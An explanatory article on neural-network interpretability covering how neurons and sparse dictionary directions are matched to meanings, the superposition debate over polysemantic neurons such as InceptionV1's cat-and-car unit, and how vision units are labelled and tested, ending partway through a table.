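# Feature dictionaries in neural networks: how neurons and sparse directions are matched to meanings, and how the match is tested

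## What it means for a neuron or a direction to represent something

A feature dictionary is a list of units inside a trained neural network, with a description of what each unit represents and the evidence for that description. An entry might describe a unit as tracking whether a product review is favourable, or as responding to the fronts of cars. A trained network contains millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, compile dictionaries to supply the labels. The units can be the network's own neurons, or combinations of neurons that a second, smaller model has learned to pick out. In both cases, the meaning of an entry depends on what "represents" means, and researchers have used the word in several different ways.

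### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer computes for one position of the input. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, taken just after the nonlinearity. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 numbers for each position, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional activation space.

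Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. Both kinds of block take input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. The MLPs contain neurons in the strict sense. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense, because no nonlinearity acts on them one by one.

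A convolutional vision network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel. The activation vector at one position in the image holds one number per channel, and "neuron" in these networks usually means a channel. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them like tokens. It also has an extra token, called CLS, that gathers information for the final classification.

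A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. The dot product of an activation vector and a direction is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Each neuron has a direction, with a 1 in that neuron's place and 0 everywhere else. Nearly all other directions mix many neurons.

The neurons' directions differ from the infinitely many others in a layer because of the nonlinearity. In a layer with two neurons, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the plane is first rotated by 45 degrees, the vector becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The layer's output therefore depends on where the axes are, and training can take advantage of this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis.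 A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The residual stream lacks that incentive. Every block reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix of weights, so one could rotate the stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. In practice, though, some coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. Yet rotating a version of the model with a simplified normalisation step barely changed its performance, so the model did not need those axes. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis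 in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which favours no set of axes. The outlier coordinates appeared only with Adam. A coordinate can therefore take extreme values as a side effect of how training adjusts the weights, so a large value is poor evidence that the coordinate has a meaning.

### What counts as a feature

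A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network detects, but the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider defining a feature as any function of the input, but find this too broad because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat".

One alternative is to count only concepts that people can name. This is convenient for writing the dictionary, because its descriptions are in words. But it excludes by definition anything a network has learned that people haven't discovered. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might rely on a chemical pattern that chemists have no term for.

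"Toy Models of Superposition" favors defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in many vision models. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to test, because the paper doesn't specify how large is "sufficiently large", so any failure to find the neuron can be explained by saying the network was too small.

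A feature can instead be defined as a variable that the network's later steps depend on, whether or not anyone can name it. This definition fits the approach that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls reverse engineering, which is to take the network apart first and then work out what each part does. The opposite approach starts from a list of human concepts and looks for parts that match. The drawback of defining features by what later steps depend on is that only experiments on the running network can establish that something is a feature, and information in the activations that does not affect anything is excluded.

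A workable compromise is to define a "feature" as a property of the input that the network represents and may use. The claim that the network does use it then needs separate evidence.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features correspond to directions in a network's activation space. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". "Linear" describes only the step from features to activation vector. Whether a sentence is sarcastic may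 be a very complicated function of its words and still be represented by a single direction.

It is reasonable to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature represented this way in one step. Other encodings would take extra layers to decode.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not directions. They propose that every claim of linear representation should name one model, one layer, one feature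 and one set of data.

Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a labelled concept, on its activations. Linear probes trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the probes were trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The activations had encoded the board state along directions, but relative to the current player instead of by colour. So a failed search for a direction may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong concept.

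Reading a feature is also different from writing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a vector added to the activations are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. For example, suppose that in two dimensions feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to an activation vector raises A and leaves B unchanged. But the dot product with (1, 0) gives the strength of A plus 0.6 times the strength of B. Measuring A alone requires the weights (1, −0.75), which cancel B's contribution. A correct probe for A and a correct steering vector for A would therefore point in different directions.

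### Three claims in one sentence

"Unit u represents concept c" can make any of these claims:

- **Readable:** an observer who sees only the value of u can tell whether c is present.
- **Selective:** u fires for c and for little else.
- **Used:** later parts of the network act on u because it carries c.

Imagine a network that sorts photographs into those with a dog and those without. One of its units responds to grass. Most dogs in the test photographs happen to be on lawns, so the unit predicts "dog" rather well. It also fires for every football pitch, and the later layers give it no weight. "Dog" is readable from this unit and that is all. (Test it on dogs indoors and even that goes.)

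Another unit responds only to Dalmatians, and nothing else in the network uses its output either. It is perfectly selective for dogs, since a dog is present whenever it fires. But it doesn't fire for other breeds, so an observer relying on it alone would miss nearly all dogs.

A network can use a unit to detect dogs even if the unit isn't selective for them. For example, a unit might respond weakly to fur and strongly to brickwork and printed text, so that on its own it detects dogs barely better than chance. The next layer can still give it a positive weight for its response to fur and add it to a couple of hundred similar units, so that their responses to other things cancel out. The unit must carry some information about dogs to be used this way, but it can be too little for a probe to be of much help.

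Real networks show the same kinds of mismatch. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a white grid. They trained probes to recover the count from single tokens. They also used activation patching, copying an activation vector from the run on one image into the run on another to see whether the model's answer changed. In the last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the tokens for image patches containing shapes, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. The model classifies from the CLS token, so by then the image-patch tokens have little or no way left to affect the output.

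The middle layers showed the reverse. Huang and Chang took a shape that appeared in both a one-shape and a two-shape image, and copied its vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, though probes on such vectors recovered the count only weakly. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten options, which is harder than shifting the answer by one, as the patch did. With three or four shapes, patching often restored only part of the count. The safer reading is that these vectors carry a rough signal about the total, which the model uses.

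A language model's activations can also contain information that its output doesn't reflect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 74 percent of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model is a good test case for the three claims. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. This older design reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The network was trained only to predict the next byte of text, but one of the 4,096 units in its memory tracked whether the review was positive or negative.

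Sentiment can clearly be read from the unit. A threshold on its value classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. This small gap shows that the other units add little once one has the sentiment neuron. It does not establish Radford and colleagues' suggestion that the neuron held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment, because the gap would also be small if the other units duplicated that information.

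They largely do. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers with and without the neuron on four sets of reviews and got these accuracies, in percent:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
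| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

The classifier performed almost as well without the sentiment neuron. On the Stanford data, most of 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is still just as readable, but a dictionary entry reading "sentiment" would be wrong if it implied that sentiment is stored only there.

Selectivity is much less certain. On IMDB, the neuron's values form two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. But reviews are mostly praise and complaint, so this doesn't show how the neuron responds to other kinds of text, such as a recipe or a legal contract. The concept also needs careful definition, because Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is different from the verdict of a whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest found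 that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut their classifier's accuracy on the Stanford data from 92 to 52 percent. The classifier used all the units, so this is indirect evidence about the one neuron, but it suggests that the network's final state depends heavily on the most recent text.

Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews with the neuron fixed at +1 or −1. The positive setting produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and the negative one produced complaints about broken goods, sometimes with a compliment mixed in. They published only a handful of random samples and did not report how often the tone matched the setting. Still, the samples show that the neuron can push the output in the direction its label predicts, which a probe could not show. Testing whether the network depends on the neuron in normal operation would require silencing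 it and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletion did not test this, because they removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and left the network itself unchanged.

Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment may have ended up on a single neuron because the network's gates, which multiply its memory unit by unit, favour features that line up with the axes. This would make the neurons a privileged basis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment across a range of transformers. Interventions on that direction confirmed that it affects what the models do.

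### Writing an activation vector with a dictionary

A dictionary needs many directions at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use a formula that has since become standard. With the leftover error written out, it is

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + r

Here x is an activation vector and b is a constant vector, the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction, fixed once the dictionary is finished. Each fᵢ is a number that depends on the input and gives the strength of entry i. The last term, r, is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The dictionary is sparse if only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero for any one input. The number of entries n can be far larger than the number of neurons: Bricken and colleagues concentrate on a dictionary of 4,096 entries for a layer of 512. (Why a layer might hold more features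 than it has neurons is the subject of the superposition hypothesis.)

A layer's own neurons fit the same formula if b is zero, dᵢ is the axis of neuron i, and fᵢ is that neuron's value. The sum then rebuilds x exactly, with r equal to zero, and no training is needed. But this dictionary may not be sparse, and its entries may not each have a single meaning. For example, suppose a layer of four neurons has the activation vector (0, 3, 0, 1). The neuron dictionary needs two entries to describe it, with strengths 3 and 1. If the second and fourth neurons always fire together in that proportion when the input mentions a court case, then a dictionary with the direction (0, 0.95, 0, 0.32) needs just one entry, with strength 3.16, and "court case" can be its description. Bricken and colleagues had good reason to want entries with single meanings, because one neuron in their small language model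 responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Any set of directions that rebuilds x well satisfies the formula, whether or not the directions mean anything. Bricken and colleagues explicitly leave open whether networks are really composed of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. They say that a good dictionary, besides having a small error, should let people interpret both what activates an entry and what the entry does to later layers, and that the entries together should account for a good part of what the layer does.

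An entry in a learned dictionary, like a single neuron, can meet one of those demands and fail another. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that detects truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into the entries of a learned dictionary. They ranked the entries by how closely each lined up with the probe, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 100 entries in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Removing shared entries flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of entries from the probe's list alone flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

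Part of that contrast is due to selection, because the shared entries had already passed a test of influence on the output. A comparison without that filter is more informative. The 16 entries best aligned with the probe flipped about 6 percent of answers, while 16 entries that Tiwari and colleagues chose by both alignment and how strongly each entry fires flipped nearly 18 percent. Someone who labelled entries "truth" by their alignment with the probe would mostly have picked ones that the model's answers hardly depend on.

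## Why one neuron may seem to have several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, like the one that fired for both academic citations and Korean text. Such neurons occur in both image models and language models. The term describes what activates a neuron without explaining why. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features have to share neurons.

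Researchers often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, which makes superposition look better established as an explanation than it is. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped introduce the idea six years earlier.

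### How many directions fit in a space

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to one another. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fits grows exponentially with d.

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. A standard argument using random directions shows that a d-dimensional space contains at least e^(ε²d/4) directions whose pairwise overlaps are all smaller than ε. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 28,000 directions. Raising ε to 0.2 increases the guaranteed number to more than 10^17. A wide layer therefore has enormous capacity, but how much depends heavily on the overlap the network can tolerate.

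The features must also be recoverable after the network has packed them in. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that deals with this problem. Squeezing a long list of numbers into a shorter one normally destroys information, but the original list can often be recovered if nearly all its numbers are zero.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows what can go wrong. Give three features these directions, which are 120 degrees apart:

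d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose an input contains only feature 1, at strength 2. The activation vector is 2d₁ = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths of the three features.

Suppose that features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1. The activation vector is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and its dot products with the three feature directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which leaves readings of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, though the first two should be 1. Each feature has lowered the other's reading by 0.5, an effect called interference. If all three features are present at strength 1, the activation vector is (0, 0) and all three readings are 0.

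The effect of this interference depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then at least one of the other two features accompanies feature 1 only about 2 percent of the time. If each is present in half of all inputs, this rises to 75 percent, and the scheme is useless.

The vector (0.5, 0.866) still contains enough information to recover d₁ + d₂, because no other combination of at most two features gives it. A more elaborate decoder could therefore work out that both strengths are 1, but a decoder that uses only a single dot product and ReLU for each feature can't.

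Each of the three directions has a single meaning, but neither of the two coordinates does. The first coordinate goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3. The second goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3. Someone who examined the coordinates one at a time would therefore find them confusing.

### The toy network

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce arrangements like this by itself. They made up data in which each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

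h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, as in the worked example, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, or how heavily errors in that feature count. It stands in for the fact that some features are more useful than others for a real network's task.

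Without the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the rest, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, it does the same for dense features, but when features are sparse it can represent more of them than it has dimensions. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data kept two features, at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

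Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the error caused by interference. In the linear network, the error always outweighs the benefit. ReLU removes some of the interference. When only one feature is present, it sets negative dot products to zero, as it did with the two −1s above. A slightly negative b pushes small positive overlaps below zero, so ReLU removes those too.

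A feature's importance helps determine whether it shares dimensions with other features. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features went into superposition first, and the most important ones joined only as the data became sparser. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or it can store them as +1 and −1, but then it can't represent both at once. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and relative importance, the best solution switched abruptly between these options, which they compare to a phase change in physics.

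They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For feature i, the measure is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. In the three-feature example, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, each belonging to a regular shape:

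| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy set-up. The network in these experiments has no neurons in its middle layer, because no nonlinearity acts on h, so they trained a version with a ReLU there too, using ten features and five neurons. At low sparsity, each neuron represented one feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. A layer can therefore have many readable neurons and still have superposition among the others. Another version computed the absolute value of each feature while the features were in superposition, which shows that networks can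 perform at least simple calculations on features stored this way.

These results show that superposition can happen, and roughly when. They give much less evidence about how common it is in real networks, as the paper acknowledges. The made-up features also don't resemble one another, since the network receives each as a separate number, and this is important to the later dispute. In a photograph, a fox's face looks somewhat like a cat's, and a network may put them on the same neuron for that reason alone.

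### Other routes to a mixed neuron

A layer can contain neurons with mixed meanings even when it has at least as many neurons as features. For example, in a layer with two neurons and two features, French text might raise only neuron 1, while legal text raises both neurons equally. Neuron 1 then looks polysemantic because the features don't both line up with the neurons' axes. Subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's still gives the strength of "French" exactly, with no interference, because there are no more features than neurons. If the feature directions were perpendicular, rotating the axes to match them would remove every mixture, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

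Training can also produce mixed neurons by accident. Every neuron starts with random weights, so it may happen to respond slightly to two useful features. Training can strengthen both responses, and if later layers can still use the neuron's mixed output, training does little to separate them.

The apparent mix of meanings may instead come from the investigator's tools. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to make an image that excites a neuron by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's value. For one neuron in an image classifier, this produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. A set of deliberately varied images showed that the eyes were unnecessary and that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with similar colour and texture also excited it. Someone with only the single image and the photographs could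 easily have labelled the neuron "dog heads and spoons".

Or the inputs may share a concept that nobody has noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes an example in which Cammarata found a language-model neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses containing Base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits), and to some Bengali. These inputs looked unrelated, but decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr" in them, and translating the Bengali suggested the same connection.

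### The cat-and-car neuron

One well-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, which is channel 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Feature Visualization* presented it in 2017 as an example of "strange mixtures of ideas", because images optimised to excite it showed cats, foxes and cars.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these had nothing in common, because the images optimised to activate the neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Optimisation tends to add details that raise the neuron's value, so this is decent evidence that whiskers and shiny metal matter. It is weaker evidence against a shared shape, since a face with eyes and whiskers also has an outline.

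Olah and colleagues based their argument for superposition itself on a different part of the network. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector before this mixing, the researchers concluded that the mixing served a purpose. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same place in a photograph, so later layers could still separate the two signals, and the network would need fewer neurons.

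Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed front of a bullet train also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

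The pool table and the train are the best evidence here, because a neuron that merely combined "cat" with "car" would not be expected to respond to either. The Dobermann and the snail help less, because neither is a cat or a car, so under either reading the neuron should not respond to them. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) adds support, reporting that neurons in this layer often react to several concepts, but that these are "usually still visually similar", as with satellite dishes and sombreros.

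On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say, according to Head Topics, that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This claim is more modest than "it's a V-shape neuron", and more plausible given the whiskers. Under both readings, cats and cars excite the neuron. The remaining disagreement is over whether they share it because they look alike or because they rarely appear together.

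In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues tested curve-detecting neurons by drawing artificial curves at many angles, rotating real images until the neurons stopped firing, and examining the incoming weights. To test 4e:55 in a similar way, one would draw bare Vs, then Vs with fur or metallic shine, then cats with rounded outlines. If a bare V excites the neuron nearly as much as a cat does, "V shape" is a good description. If the response to a bare V is only faint, the dictionary entry should mention cats and cars.

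Cammarata also disputes the car circuit. If the car feature were in superposition among the dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to combine those neurons to recover it, and he says that none does. He says the neurons detect poses that cars, dogs and other objects share, and that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires. That is a serious gap in the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but it is hard to prove that nothing later combines the neurons, because many later neurons could each use the combination slightly, through weights too small to stand out.

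### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes an alternative that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related meanings during training, which can then lead to others. His example is a language-model neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, but someone who saw only the neuron after training might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated meanings.

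The idea goes back to 2021 work on CLIP, a model that learns from images and text together. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These look nothing alike but are obviously connected. Cammarata had not watched such neurons form at the time, but he has since followed neurons through training and reports the same branching everywhere he has looked.

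Cammarata's largest piece of evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. The original's last layer was notoriously hard to interpret, and the *Feature Visualization* appendix calls its images "mostly nonsensical collages". He attributes this to an architecture that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the problem worse. He kept the model size and training data the same but applied architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

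Better tools alone don't explain the change, because he also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still hard to read. Even there, the least readable neurons he could find had come to respond to related concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features to share them, because the improved network is no bigger and learns from the same images.

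The last layer is a fairly easy test, however. It has 1,024 channels and feeds a classifier with about 1,000 classes, so it has about one channel per class. Language models have far more to represent, though Cammarata estimates in a preliminary audit of one, Qwen3-32B, that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job. A neuron's strong responses can also be easy to interpret while its weak ones carry other information. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found that some previously uninterpretable neurons helped to represent interpretable features.

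Changing the size of the network is a better test of whether unrelated features share neurons because there are too few neurons. If that were the cause, small networks should have many neurons that respond to odd mixtures of features. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The small networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

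Superposition theory allows for some of this coarsening. When two features in the toy network tended to occur together and there was room for only one, the network stored their average. But different makes of car look alike without necessarily occurring together, and the toy data can't represent that kind of similarity.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The two explanations differ most clearly on which features share a neuron. In the toy network, features that never occurred together tended to interfere, preferably by pointing in opposite directions, while features that occurred together were at right angles where there was room. Recursive generalization predicts that features share a neuron because they are related, whether or not they occur together. "iy" and "diy" are a good test case because every "diy" contains an "iy", so the toy network would ideally have put them at right angles.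 Cats and cars are a poor test case because they have a shape in common and also seldom overlap in a photograph.

Superposition could group the same features together each time a network is trained, so checking whether groupings recur is not a reliable test for it. Cammarata describes superposition as folding features together almost arbitrarily, which suggests that the groupings should vary. But Elhage and colleagues found that how features co-occur strongly influences which ones end up together.

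Training history is more promising. If a neuron's meanings arose by branching, saved copies of the network from different stages of training should show each new meaning appearing next to an older one. A neuron that responds to car fronts and later starts responding to Korean poetry as well would count against branching. It is hard to decide what counts as "next to", because almost any two things have something in common if described vaguely enough. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. One safeguard is to write the description down before looking at new inputs, then check whether it predicts which of them excite the neuron.

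The remaining test is to look for the mechanisms that superposition requires. Later neurons would have to combine several mixed neurons to recover one feature and cancel the others. There should also be connections that don't contribute to the network's computation and exist only because directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a whole model works, rather than only how it behaves on single examples. Their evidence also comes from toy models. A convincing case in a trained network would show the mixed neurons, a later neuron that recovers one feature from them, and a loss of accuracy when the supposedly unrelated features appear together.

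## Labelling the neurons of a vision model

The cat-and-car neuron is one of roughly seven thousand units in its network, too many to discuss each at that length, so researchers follow a routine to label a whole vision model. They record each unit's response to a large set of images, look at the strongest responses and a sample of weaker ones, and sometimes synthesise an image that excites the unit. They then match the unit to a concept and, ideally, check the match by intervening on the unit or the image.

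### Collecting and synthesising images

A label based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly may be wrong. For example, if a unit's top nine photographs all show lighthouses, but images in the middle of its activation range show chimneys and church towers, the label "lighthouse" is too narrow.

Many evaluations test a description only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) selected units whose top 20 images resembled one another and used a language model to describe what those images shared. Two models then checked the descriptions against the same images and found that they fitted about 83 percent of them. Because the check used only those images, it doesn't measure what else activates a unit or how many images fit the description without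 activating it.

Feature visualization creates an image instead of finding one, by repeating this step from a start of random noise:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the image and a(x) is the unit's activation. The gradient ∇a(x) lists how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the step size. Repeating this step alone tends to produce noise-like patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image at random between steps, which favors patterns that still activate the unit after such changes.

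Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people to predict which images would excite a unit. Natural photographs helped more than synthesised images for every model they tested. This was despite the expected advantage of a synthesised image, which should contain mainly what raises the activation, whereas a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, also contains sea and sky.

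Synthesised images can also mislead. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) added circuits to a network so that a unit's visualization showed an arbitrary pattern, while the unit's behaviour on natural photographs stayed the same. This works because synthesised images look unlike photographs, so a circuit can detect them and process them separately. Somebody has to add such a circuit, so this result alone doesn't discredit ordinary visualizations. But they also found that unmodified networks process visualizations very differently from photographs. Synthesised images are a reasonable source of guesses about a unit, but those guesses should then be tested on photographs.

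### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the matching step. They merged five image collections into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but textures and scenes apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

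For each unit, the method finds the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole dataset. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that value. The marked pixels form the unit's mask M, and the pixels that carry a concept's label form the concept's mask L. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, added up over all the images:

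IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask has 400 pixels, the mask for "car" has 900, and they share 100. The union has 400 + 900 − 100 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,200 = 0.083. This is about double the cut-off, so the unit enters the dictionary as a car detector, even though 300 of the 400 pixels where it responds strongly are not on a car.

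Scores are low partly because of the method. The unit's mask always covers about 0.5 percent of the pixels, so if a concept covers 5 percent, even a mask lying entirely inside it scores only 0.1. A concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels, or less than 0.02 percent, can't reach 0.04. These limits don't account for a refinement that scores each concept only on images labelled for that kind of concept. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

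A unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis, replacing hand-drawn masks with a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. One unit in a scene classifier matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. On a separate set of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, although the network's training labels named only scenes. So a unit with an IoU near 0.08 might be a good detector or a poor one, and someone has to check where the rest of its response falls to find out which.

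Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described a unit's top image patches. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places, and counted only units that people had already found interpretable:

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
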